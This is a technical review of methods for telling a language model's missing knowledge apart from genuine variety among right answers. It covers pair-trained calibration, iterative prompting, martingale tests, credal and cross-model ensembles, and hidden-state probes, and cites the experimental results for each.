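For such questions, it may help to ask for every right answer instead of one. The variety then appears within each response, so a model that knows all three components can give the same list every time. Yang and colleagues used this format for the original MAQA, scored models by the share of listed answers that were right, and measured entropy at the first token of each answer. On factual questions, the entropy's AUROC was 0.644 for Qwen 1.5 7B and 0.687 for Mistral 7B, compared with 0.718 and 0.690 on a separate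 set of questions with one right answer. Agreement among five complete responses also remained a good predictor of correctness. These drops in AUROC are much smaller than the losses in Tomov and colleagues' test, but the approach only works when there are few enough right answers to list, which excludes requests such as translating a paragraph or summarising a report.

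## Show the model one answer and see whether the next changes

Tomov and colleagues' negative result applies to the distribution of a single answer, which is all that repeatedly sampling the same prompt can reveal. A joint distribution over several answers also shows how much seeing one answer would change the forecast of the next, which distinguishes the fair coin from the joke-shop coin.

### What a joint distribution records

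A theorem that de Finetti published in 1929 shows how much a joint distribution can reveal. A forecaster's predictions are exchangeable if the order of the outcomes makes no difference, so that she considers heads, heads, tails as likely as tails, heads, heads. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use the theorem to connect such predictions with Bayesian learning. If her predictions are exchangeable for sequences of every length, she forecasts exactly as if she had a second-order distribution π over an unknown true probability θ, and considered the outcomes independent once θ is fixed:

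P(y₁, …, yₙ) = ∫ p(y₁ | θ) × … × p(yₙ | θ) π(θ) dθ.

She doesn't have to write π down, because her forecasts of long sequences determine it. For a coin, her probability of k heads in a row is the average of θᵏ under π. Her forecast for one toss gives only the average of θ, her forecast for two heads in a row adds the average of θ², and longer runs add the higher powers.

This information can change what someone should do. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes a player who wants as many heads as possible and chooses between a fair coin and a joke-shop coin before every toss. Over ten tosses, the fair coin gives five heads on average, but the player does better by tossing the joke-shop coin first. If it lands heads, she keeps it and gets ten heads. If it lands tails, she switches and expects 4.5 heads from the other nine tosses. Her average is therefore 7.25. Two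 separate forecasts of 50% give her no reason to try this. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows that a broad class of decision problems requires accurate joint predictions.

Osband and colleagues also compared seven kinds of neural network on simulated classification problems. On single predictions, the networks were almost equally good, with average KL divergences between 0.122 and 0.130. On ten predictions taken together, the divergences ranged from 0.947 to 1.375. Networks with better joint predictions did better in a decision task, but the quality of single predictions did not correlate significantly with success.

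### Train on pairs of answers

Osband and colleagues' joint predictions concern different inputs, whereas Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, use two answers to the same input. Each training example contains a question and two independent answers, such as labels from two people who didn't confer. The model learns to predict the first answer from the question, and the second from the question and the first answer. The title compares this to an exam, where a student who doesn't know the answer can improve her guess by looking at a neighbour's paper, but an expert gains nothing from it.

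To score an answer y, they calculate its probability twice, once from the question alone and once with y already in the prompt as the first answer:

V(y) = p(y) × [p(y | y) − p(y)].

| Coin | Heads on the first toss | Heads after one head | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Wholly unknown bias | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/12 |
| Two heads or two tails | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |

V is the variance of θ, the unknown true probability of y. The product p(y) × p(y | y) is the probability that both answers are y, which equals the average of θ². Subtracting the square of the average θ gives V. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) gives m(1 − m) as the upper limit on V for a yes-or-no outcome with forecast m. For a forecast of 50% the limit is 1/4, which the joke-shop coin reaches.

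So far V describes only what the forecaster believes, and she may be wrong. Johnson and colleagues' main theorem gives the condition under which V is also correct. A model usually fails to distinguish some inputs from others. For example, it may give every coin in a bag a 50% chance of heads because it cannot tell the coins apart. The model is second-order calibrated if, within each group of inputs it treats alike, its forecast equals the average true probability and its V equals the variance of the true probabilities. The theorem states that a model is second-order calibrated exactly when it is calibrated, in the ordinary sense, at predicting pairs.

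The bag of coins shows why. A coin with probability θ of heads lands heads twice in two flips with probability θ². Across the bag, the share of coins that land heads twice is the average of θ², so a model calibrated on pairs must predict that average. Subtracting the square of the average θ leaves the variance of θ.

If a model is calibrated on pairs, V measures epistemic uncertainty in both senses, as the spread of the model's beliefs and as the average squared gap between its forecast and the truth. Checking for this calibration also reveals misplaced certainty. Someone who is sure that a bag of joke-shop coins contains only fair ones will predict two heads a quarter of the time and see them half the time. However, the guarantee holds only on average, over questions like those in the training data, and does not extend to new kinds of question.

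V also gives a confidence interval. Among answers with a given V, the true probability lies within √(V/0.05) of the forecast at least 95% of the time. This margin is 0.1 when V is 0.0005, but more than 1 when V is 1/12, which is too wide to rule out any probability.

The two answers in a training pair must be independent. If an engineer has only one answer per question and uses it twice, the model learns that the second answer always repeats the first. Then p(y | y) is 1 and V is p(y) × [1 − p(y)], which is 1/4 for both the fair coin and the joke-shop coin. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025), which extends the method to numerical predictions, likewise concludes that a model trained on repeated answers can estimate only the total uncertainty.

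Engineers can also use pairs to check a model that wasn't trained on them. Suppose a model gives an outcome the probability f, the true probability is p, and y₁ and y₂ are two independent results, recorded as 1 or 0. Then the average of (y₁ − f)(y₂ − f) is (p − f)². With a forecast of 0.5, two tosses of a coin with the same face on both sides always match, so the product is always 1/4. Two tosses of a fair coin match half the time, so the product is 1/4 or −1/4 equally often and averages zero. Johnson and colleagues use this to correct the confidence intervals of any yes-or-no forecaster, however badly calibrated. The check works for a large batch of questions but gives little information about any one of them.

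### Images, digits of π and a frozen lake

Johnson and colleagues first tested pair training on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs. At least 50 people sorted each photograph into one of ten categories, such as truck or deer. The researchers used the share of people who chose each label as the reference distribution, so they could compare V with the real squared error. They trained on two randomly chosen labels per image and kept half of the images for testing.

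They also made a harder version by splitting each class into three arbitrary subclasses, which adds variety no model can predict, and scrambling the middle of every image, which makes the images harder to learn. A good method should give a variance close to its actual squared error.

| Method | Reported variance | Actual error | Reported variance, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
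| One network, counting all spread as ignorance | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Eight networks, using their disagreement | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pairs, standard network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, SNGP network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

SNGP is a network design that accounts for how far an image is from the training images. The eight networks disagreed no more on the harder version, although their error nearly tripled. Averages can match by luck, so the researchers also compared reported and actual errors within 100 bins. The gap was 0.009 for the SNGP network trained on pairs and 0.039 for the best method without pairs. The SNGP network's accuracy was 94.9% with or without training on pairs.

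On a version with scrambled images but no extra classes, the standard network trained on pairs had a gap of 0.056, while the method that counts all spread as ignorance had a gap of 0.051. Most of the uncertainty in that version was ignorance, so counting all of it as ignorance did little harm.

The second experiment used text. The researchers trained a small language model, with 19 million parameters, on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". Each came with two randomly chosen true replies, which varied in wording and content. One reply might name the digit, and another might say that it is even or spell it out. Early digits appeared more often than later ones, so the model learned them better. To detect false replies, they used a ratio instead of a difference:

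C(y) = p(y) / p(y | y).

If the model is calibrated on pairs, C is between 0 and 1, and the share of replies that the true distribution would never produce is at most the average of 1 − C. For the joke-shop coin, C is 1/2 for heads, so 1 − C is also 1/2, which equals the chance that heads is impossible.

The model had learned digit 236 but not digit 2506, and its replies show how the ratio works.

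| Digit | Reply | Probability at first | Probability after the same reply | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 236 | "That's eight" | 5.7% | 5.5% | 1.0 |
| 2506 | "That's an even number" | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0.53 |
| 2506 | "Sure, that's six" | 0.8% | 3.2% | 0.25 |

All these replies have low probabilities because there are many ways to answer. The choice of wording affects both probabilities about equally, so it mostly cancels out of the ratio. The ratio is then roughly the chance that the claim is true, which is about one half because about half of all digits are even.

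The researchers drew 120 replies for each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false replies was generally slightly below 1 − C, as the theorem predicts. When they used C to decide which replies to keep, the error rate was similar to or lower than when they used the reply's probability, its length-normalized probability, or the number of samples with the same meaning.

The ratio failed on some rare mistakes. One sampled reply stated that digit 236, an eight, is spelled with eight letters. The model gave that reply an even lower probability the second time, so C was about 15,000. The researchers therefore recommend rejecting replies whose C is far from 1 in either direction.

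In the third experiment, a model with 85 million parameters imitated experts who had to get past a frozen lake on a grid. One of the lake's nine squares was unsafe. The experts always knew which one, but the model's input showed it in only half of the examples. Crossing the middle of the lake earned 20 points and going round earned 19, so the experts often crossed. A model that only imitated them would also cross when its input did not show the unsafe square.

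The researchers rejected every path whose C differed from 1 by more than 0.05. This left only paths round the lake when the model could not see the unsafe square, but kept most of the safe shortcuts when it could. The example is useful because the model never saw an expert make an unsafe move.

These results are encouraging, but the researchers built each task so that independent pairs were available. They did not train a general-purpose language model this way.

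### What more answers add

Pairs of answers determine only the mean and variance of the true probability. Suppose a quarter of the coins in a bag have two heads, and the rest land heads a third of the time. A coin from this bag has a 1/2 chance of landing heads once and a 1/3 chance of landing heads twice, just like a coin of wholly unknown bias. The chance of three heads differs, at 5/18 for the bag and 1/4 for the other coin. The difference could matter to someone who needs to know whether tails is possible, since a quarter of the coins in the bag cannot land tails.

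*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the method from two answers to k. A model calibrated at predicting k independent answers gives the correct averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θᵏ. As k grows, the model approaches higher-order calibration, in which its whole second-order distribution matches the spread of true probabilities among the inputs it treats alike.

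Convergence is slow. The remaining distance, measured on a scale from 0 to 2, is at most the number of possible answers divided by 2√k. Reducing this bound to 0.1 requires k = 100 with two possible answers and k = 2,500 with ten.

Ahdritz and colleagues show that two answers (k = 2) are enough to estimate aleatoric uncertainty if it is measured by Brier entropy, which is 4θ(1 − θ) for a yes-or-no question. Two are enough because the average Brier entropy depends only on the averages of θ and θ². This average is 1 for the fair coin, 2/3 for the coin of unknown bias and 0 for the joke-shop coin. The usual entropy contains a logarithm, so estimating it accurately takes more answers.

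They also tested a version that does not retrain the model. Using an ordinary image classifier, they sorted half of the CIFAR-10H images into 100 bins by predicted class and confidence, then recorded which sets of k labels people had given in each bin. On the other half, estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate as k increased, with a clear gain beyond k = 2.

The images with mostly epistemic uncertainty tended to show objects from odd angles or in close crops, and people recognised them easily. Those with mostly aleatoric uncertainty were often of poor quality, and people disagreed about them. An engineer could use this difference to choose which kinds of image to add to the training data.

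The amount of data required limits the method. With ten classes, and labels allowed to repeat, there are 55 possible sets of two labels, 2,002 sets of five and 92,378 sets of ten. The number of examples that Ahdritz and colleagues' guarantee requires grows in proportion to these counts. Open-ended text has far too many possible answers for this kind of counting.

Independent answers may also be impossible to get. Several doctors can read the same X-ray, but each patient has only one outcome. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that when a small model is trained to imitate a larger one, the larger model can supply as many answers as needed. The small model's epistemic uncertainty would then be about the larger model's answers, which may be wrong.

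### Try it on an ordinary language model

Text from the web seldom contains two independent answers to one prompt. People who reply on a forum have often read the earlier replies, and websites copy from each other. In 2024 Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed iterative prompting, which applies the same idea to a model that nobody trained on pairs. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adapts the method to computer programs and sets out the procedure:

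1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Add an answer to the prompt and ask the model to answer again.
3. Group the answers by meaning.
4. Multiply the probability of each first answer by the probability of each second answer given the first. This gives a joint distribution q.
5. Calculate the mutual information between the first and second answers.

The mutual information between the two answers is 0 nats if the second does not depend on the first. It would be 0.06 nats for two tosses of the coin of unknown bias and 0.69 nats for the joke-shop coin.

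This number is a lower bound on the model's error. Suppose the true answers are independent and have the distribution p*. Write q₁ and q₂ for the model's distributions of the first and second answers. Then

KL(q ‖ p* × p*) = I(Y₁; Y₂) + KL(q₁ ‖ p*) + KL(q₂ ‖ p*).

The last two terms cannot be negative, so the divergence on the left is at least the mutual information, whatever the true distribution is. A single distribution gives no such bound because it could match the true distribution exactly.

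A low bound does not show that the model is right, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer has a mutual information of zero. A high bound shows that the model is wrong about the pair of answers, but the model may still be right about each answer on its own. Suppose a model gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, then repeats whatever result is in the prompt. Its mutual information is 0.69 nats, the same as for the joke-shop coin, although the model has nothing to learn about the coin.

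This is a serious problem because language models tend to copy from their context. Documents often contain repeated text, so a model that predicts text well will often raise the probability of text that has already appeared, even if its training data clearly supported a different answer.

The wording of the second request can also have the opposite effect. If the prompt asks for "another" component of the fire triangle after "heat", even a model that knows all three components will choose between "fuel" and "oxygen", which gives a mutual information of ln 3 − ln 2, or 0.41 nats. These effects may help explain why iterative prompting did little better than guessing on MAQA* in Tomov and colleagues' tests.

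### Whether language models update coherently

De Finetti's theorem also requires exchangeable predictions, but a language model's predictions may not be exchangeable. Falck and colleagues tested this for in-context learning, in which a model learns from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. They checked for the martingale property, which exchangeable predictions must have. This property requires a forecaster's current prediction to equal the average of the predictions she would make after imagining the next outcome.

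Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 60%. If that probability would move to 70% after the model generates a head and to 45% after it generates a tail, the average is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.60, which meets the condition. If it would instead move to 80% and 60%, the average is 0.72, so the forecast would rise by an average of 12 points based only on outcomes the model generated. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination.

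They gave several models the results of 50 coin tosses and had them generate 25 or 100 more. The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4. With 25 generated tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, though GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins. With 100, more models fell outside that range. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on text records of patients' symptoms and diseases.

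Some failures on long sequences are to be expected because, as Falck and colleagues note, small chances of error add up. A model with a 1% chance of losing the pattern at each step has a 22% chance of losing it within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. The results on short sequences are more relevant to iterative prompting, which needs only a few answers.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, studied those first few answers by asking Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row and reading the exact probabilities of the options at every step. Unlike Falck and colleagues' models, Llama had no earlier data to use. The average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Iterative prompting relies on these early answers, where this model was least coherent.

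Putting five of the model's independently sampled answers into the prompt greatly reduced the drift. Kim and colleagues suggest that the earlier answers summarize the model's uncertainty. They also reduced the drift by fine-tuning the model, without making it less accurate. They add that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but do not prove it.

Another study, *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), found incoherence in how models reason. A coherent reasoner may change its mind, but nobody should be able to predict the direction from its starting belief. The researchers had one model rate the beliefs another expressed at the start and end of its reasoning, then measured how strongly the starting belief predicted the change.

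He and colleagues tested models from the GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families on forecasting questions, debates about values and decisions on academic papers. In all three areas, the models tended to move further in the direction they already favoured. On questions with known answers, a stronger tendency went with less accurate predictions. Random errors in rating the models' initial beliefs would produce the opposite pattern, so they cannot explain the result. They also cite a more favourable finding by Gupta and colleagues, that language models can update much as a Bayesian would when shown many coin tosses.

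Even perfect coherence would not show that a model's spread comes from missing knowledge. Suppose an urn holds one red and one black ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. The draws are exchangeable and have the martingale property. After one red ball, the chance of a second is 2/3, the same as the chance of a second head after one head with the coin of unknown bias. A model that copied its earlier answers in the same proportions would pass every test of coherence and have a V of 1/12, even for a coin that its training data showed to be fair. To tell whether a model is copying or learning, an engineer has to compare its predictions with independent pairs of answers that did not come from the model.

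## Compare several models, or look inside one

Independent pairs of answers are scarce, but anyone can ask several models the same question. If models trained on much the same data still disagree, the data may not have settled the question for them. Their disagreement can then substitute for a second-order distribution.

### Why an average hides disagreement

Researchers call such a group of models an ensemble. They average the members' distributions and split the entropy of that average into two parts, treating the choice of member as the unknown truth. The first part is the average of the members' entropies, and the second is the mutual information between the output and the choice of member, which measures how much the members disagree.

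Suppose an ensemble has five members, and each assigns probabilities to the same five answers. In one ensemble, every member gives each answer a probability of 0.2. In another, each member gives 0.6 to a different answer and 0.1 to each of the rest. Both ensembles average 0.2 per answer, with an entropy of 1.61 nats, but the mutual information is 0 nats for the first and 0.38 nats for the second. Someone who sees only the average cannot tell that the members of the second ensemble disagree about which answer is most likely.

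Reporting the mutual information restores the difference, but as a single number that does not show which answers the members favour. An engineer still has to decide how much disagreement should stop the system from answering.

### Credal Large Language Models

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) keeps the members' distributions separate and treats them as a credal set. The members are LoRA adapters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) saves compute and memory in fine-tuning by leaving the model's original parameters fixed and training a small set of extra ones, called the adapter.

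In one experiment, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each had five adapters, each trained on a different random resample of the same data. The adapters also differed in size, learning rate, random seed and which parts of the network they changed. The data do not show which of these choices is right, so an answer that depends on them has weak support.

An answer's lower probability is the smallest that any adapter gives it, and its upper probability is the largest. Any weighted average of the adapters' probabilities for that answer falls between the two. The system rejects an answer if its upper probability is below the lower probability of some other answer, a test called interval dominance. It then returns every answer that remains, which may be only one.

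The table shows two cases with three members. The entropies count everything other than Paris and Lyon as one answer.

| | Members agree on Paris | One member prefers Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of Paris | 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.45, 0.70, 0.80 |
| Probabilities of Lyon | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.83 nats | 0.84 nats |
| Mutual information | 0.03 nats | 0.07 nats |
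| Interval for Paris | 0.55 to 0.80 | 0.45 to 0.80 |
| Interval for Lyon | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Result | Commits to Paris | Returns Paris and Lyon |

The entropy of the average is almost the same in both cases, but the decisions differ. Paris's lower probability is above Lyon's upper probability in the first case (0.55 versus 0.30) but below it in the second (0.45 versus 0.50).

Interval dominance can also return several answers when every member ranks the same one first. Suppose three members give Paris probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.80, and Lyon 0.30, 0.46 and 0.10. All three rank Paris first, but the system returns both cities because Lyon's highest probability, 0.46, is above Paris's lowest, 0.45. The rule is more cautious than the other decision rules for credal sets because it compares one member's probability for Paris with a different member's probability for Lyon.

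### What happened on real questions

On multiple-choice questions, the system only has to compare the probabilities of the first token. Manchingal and colleagues tested it on 500 questions from each of two science tests, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge. Depending on the model and test, the system committed to one answer on 73–91% of questions, and 89–98% of those answers were right. When it did not commit, it usually returned a short list, so it averaged 1.1 to 1.5 options across all questions.

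Each OpenBookQA question comes with a fact that supports the right answer. When the researchers corrupted that fact, the system committed to an answer on 65–71% of the questions instead of 87–92%. Of those answers, 89–95% were correct, which suggests that the models often did not need the fact.

The researchers also checked the intervals by sorting the questions into bins. The observed accuracy fell within the average interval in 24 of 30 bins. In the other six it fell below the interval, so the adapters were overconfident there.

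Open-ended questions are harder because two adapters may word the same answer differently. One CoQA passage describes Diwali, and the question asks what families make for it. The probability of "special" as the first token ranged from 3% to 94% across the Llama adapters, mainly because some gave more probability to "Special" with a capital letter. A system that used only the first token's probability would not have committed to an answer.

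The program therefore writes out whole answers. It keeps up to eight partial answers at each step, and drops a partial answer if its highest probability under any adapter is below the lower probability of a finished answer. It then groups finished answers that every adapter classifies as having the same meaning. Each adapter still assigns some probability to answers the program never wrote out. The program adds this unexplored probability to the upper probability of every group, so an incomplete search makes its estimates more cautious.

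For the Diwali question, the system found five wordings, including the reference answer "special holiday meals". All the adapters judged them equivalent. They gave the group a total probability between 0.78 and 0.87, which left at most 0.22 of the probability unexplored, so the system committed to that answer.

The next table gives the results for open questions, with the range across the three models. There were 250 questions in each setting.

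| Questions | Share on which it committed | Accuracy when it committed | Accuracy of its best answer on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 31–48% | 91–96% | 74–78% |
| CoQA with the passage corrupted | 4–8% | 22–33% | 12–14% |
| TriviaQA without a passage | 24–46% | 95–96% | 56–77% |
| TriviaQA with a passage | 1–6% | 94–100% | 76–86% |

With corrupted passages, the system committed to far fewer answers, and most of those were wrong. In the last row, the system's best answer with a passage was right at least three times in four, yet it almost never committed. The adapters formatted their answers differently, and about 80% of the probability stayed unexplored, so the system held back largely because of formatting rather than missing knowledge.

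Much of the credal method's gain over the unmodified model comes from having fine-tuned adapters at all. When each system answered only the 80% of CoQA questions on which it was most confident, accuracy with Gemma was 79.5% for the unmodified model's entropy, 83.5% for a method based on variations of one adapter, 84.5% for the averaged ensemble's entropy and 85.0% for the credal lower probability. With Qwen, the lower probability had a clearer lead over the ensemble on CoQA but did worse than the ensemble on TriviaQA. Manchingal and colleagues conclude that the ensemble is what separates corrupted from intact passages, and that the credal set contributes the decision rule.

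They present the absence of a threshold as the rule's main advantage, but their own analysis shows that it acts much like one. Let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong one cost κ and no answer be worth 0. If L is the lower probability, the lowest expected value of committing is L − κ(1 − L). This is at least zero when

L ≥ κ/(1 + κ).

When a wrong answer is as bad as a right one is good (κ = 1), the system should commit to an answer if L is at least 0.5. This test gave the same decision as the full rule on all but nine of 2,250 open questions. If a wrong answer is four times as bad as a right one is good, the threshold rises to 0.8. At that threshold, the Llama system answered 16% of the CoQA questions and got all of them right.

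### What the width of the interval depends on

All five adapters share one pretrained model. If that model learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the fine-tuning data never mention it, the adapters will probably all output Sydney and the interval will be narrow. Manchingal and colleagues list such shared errors among the method's limits.

The width of the interval also depends on the number of members, because adding an adapter can widen the interval but can never narrow it. On a set of CoQA questions, the share on which the Llama system committed at the first token fell from 39% with two adapters to 27% with five. In the imprecise Dirichlet model, by contrast, intervals narrow as evidence accumulates. The width of a credal ensemble is therefore comparable only between ensembles of the same size, and it does not measure the amount of evidence.

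What the variation between outputs measures also depends on what the designer varied. In *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025) had four models write 100,000 stories from 500 prompts under five sampling settings, such as different temperatures. They counted variation between settings as epistemic and variation within a setting as aleatoric. The choice of setting accounted for between 39.4% and 72.0% of the uncertainty, depending on the model. Temperature does not affect what a model has learned, so the variation it causes cannot be missing knowledge. Varying the training data, as Manchingal and colleagues did, is easier to defend because it tests whether the answer depends on which examples the model was trained on.

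### Disagreement among separately built models

Models from different companies have less in common than adapters on one model. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Their method needs only the text of the answers and a score for how similar two answers are. It defines three quantities for the model under test:

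- Aleatoric uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity among the model's own answers.
- Total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between its answers and those of the ensemble.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the total minus the aleatoric part.

If a model always gives the same wrong answer, and that answer's average similarity to the ensemble's answers is 0.3, the model's aleatoric uncertainty is 0 and its epistemic uncertainty is 0.7. The method can therefore catch an error that repeated sampling of one model would miss. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty, Hamidieh and colleagues found that wrong answers had clearly higher epistemic uncertainty than right ones.

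The epistemic term is less reliable by itself. Suppose one model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, while the other models are always right. If different answers have zero similarity, the model's similarity to itself is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and its similarity to the others is 0.60. Its epistemic uncertainty is then 0.52 − 0.60 = −0.08, even though it has something to learn. The total uncertainty is still sensible at 0.40, the chance that the model's answer differs from another model's.

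The experiments fit this. On TriviaQA, ranking answers by total uncertainty gave an average error rate of 0.208 over all possible cut-offs for answering, compared with 0.254 for the aleatoric term alone and 0.343 for the epistemic term alone. To keep the number of answers equal, the researchers compared ten from one model with two from each of five. The total also had a higher average AUROC than the aleatoric term on every dataset, with gains of 0.13 to 0.15 on the three where it helped most. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

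The epistemic term worked best on tasks with one right answer that all the models would phrase alike. It worked poorly for summaries, since models can summarise an article differently without any of them being wrong. Ensembles had the same weakness on questions with several right answers.

Separately built models also share more errors than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models tended to have more highly correlated errors, so this problem may grow as models improve.

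*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a broader measure on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Among pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong, it calculates the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. As the title states, an estimate of how differently two models generate their answers helps predict this share. An engineer could use such an estimate to choose models that are less likely to fail together.

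Disagreement is therefore better evidence than agreement, since models that agree may have learned the same misconception.

### Train one model to give probabilities to sets

Another design is meant to get intervals from a single model. In *Random-Set Large Language Models*, Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025) train a model to assign a degree of belief to sets of tokens as well as to single tokens. Their example is the sentence "Joe likes to play ___", where an ordinary model might give "baseball" and "basketball" 50% each.

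| | Belief in "baseball" | Belief in "basketball" | Belief in "one of the two" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe likes one, but the model does not know which | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Joe likes both equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The belief in a set of tokens is a lower bound on its probability. In the first row, the probability of "baseball" could be anything from 0 to 1, and in the second it is exactly 0.5. The notation can thus distinguish the joke-shop coin from the fair coin. To choose a token, the program divides the belief in a set equally among its members, which gives each token 50% in both rows.

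However, the training method does little to make the model use it. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has far too many subsets to include them all, so the researchers grouped similar tokens into 8,000 sets. The training target for each single token or set is 1 if it is or contains the true next token, and 0 otherwise. The average loss is lowest when the model predicts the ordinary probability that the next token belongs to the set. Suppose half of the training texts continue with "baseball" and half with "basketball". The best-fitting beliefs are 0.5 for each word and 1 for the set of both, whether each Joe likes both sports or only one. A model that fits its data perfectly would have intervals of zero width, so any width comes from imperfect fit.

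The results do not show a clear advantage for the intervals. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose for all three models tested, for example from 83.2% to 89.6% for Llama 2 7B. When the researchers replaced CoQA questions with unrelated ones, the average interval width rose from 0.13 to 0.28, but the ordinary model's entropy also rose, from 0.39 to 0.90. On OpenBookQA, the width rose only from 0.00 to 0.02. Mubashar and colleagues did not compare the method with other measures of uncertainty such as semantic entropy.

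### Whether hidden states hold more than the outputs

A language model calculates its probabilities from hidden states, which are long lists of numbers it computes layer by layer. Two prompts can lead to the same answer probabilities through different hidden states. The proof shows that no score calculated from the output distribution can separate missing knowledge from several right answers, but it does not rule out a score calculated from the hidden states.

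To test this, researchers need to know which cases involve missing knowledge. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin et al., 2024) used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. The prompt "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, which a larger model is more likely to have learned. Many continuations are natural after "Vänern is", so a larger model will be uncertain too.

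"Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models" uses places in Wikipedia articles where a small model's next-token entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. It labels the small model's uncertainty epistemic if a larger model's entropy at the same place was close to zero, and aleatoric if it was also between 2 and 3 bits. For the LLaMA models, it uses articles created after the training data ended, so that the larger model could not have memorised them.

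They then trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the small model's hidden state, to predict the label without access to the larger model. The table gives the probe's AUROC. They trained every probe only on Wikipedia.

| Small and large model | Wikipedia | Question forums | European Parliament | Computer code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
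| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

The researchers chose places where the small model's entropy was always similar, so that entropy had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.59 on Wikipedia. They also balanced the examples so that the preceding token did not give away the label. The hidden states therefore held information that the entropy lacked.

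The high scores depend partly on leaving out the intermediate cases. When the researchers included them and set the threshold at 1 bit, accuracy for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell from about 85% to about 75%.

The probe may be recognising that the next token has one right value, rather than detecting ignorance directly. Ahdritz and colleagues noticed that the places where only the small model was uncertain tended to call for dates, people's names or technical terms. A probe that relied on this cue could do well and would still be useful, because high entropy does show missing knowledge when only one value is right. Reliance on the cue may also help explain why probes did much worse on questions such as those about the fire triangle, which ask for a single fact but have several right answers.

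Using a larger model as the truth causes problems when that model also lacks the fact. If neither model has learned an obscure person's birthday, both will be uncertain, and the method will label the small model's uncertainty aleatoric. If the larger model is confidently wrong, the method will label the uncertainty epistemic, even though the larger model would not supply the missing fact. The probe predicts where a larger model would be more confident, so it is well suited to deciding when to pass a question to that model, but less suited to deciding when to consult a person.

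Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a test that requires no training. They put the text in the prompt with one of the small model's likely next tokens, added a marker that separates documents, and repeated the text. If the model lacks knowledge, it should adopt the suggested token, and its entropy should fall. In a toy experiment, a small model learned to copy suggested answers for questions with a fixed answer, but not for questions whose answer changed at random.

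On real text, this test had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71 for LLaMA 7B, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the model's entropy. The AUROC fell to 0.56 without the separator, and for the Pythia models the test did no better than entropy. Like iterative prompting, the test relies on a model's tendency to copy from its prompt, which varies for reasons other than ignorance.

### Newer internal signals

Later work looks for specific causes of error in the hidden states. Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, studied questions about a passage in the prompt. They define epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence from the true distribution of the next token, and approximate the truth by the same model with the best possible instructions. Write h for the model's final hidden state, h* for the state it would have with those instructions, and W for the fixed matrix that turns hidden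 states into token scores. Then

KL divergence ≤ 2 ‖W‖ ‖h* − h‖.

If the two states are close, the model must be close to its ideal version. The reverse does not follow, since a large distance between the states may have little effect on the probabilities.

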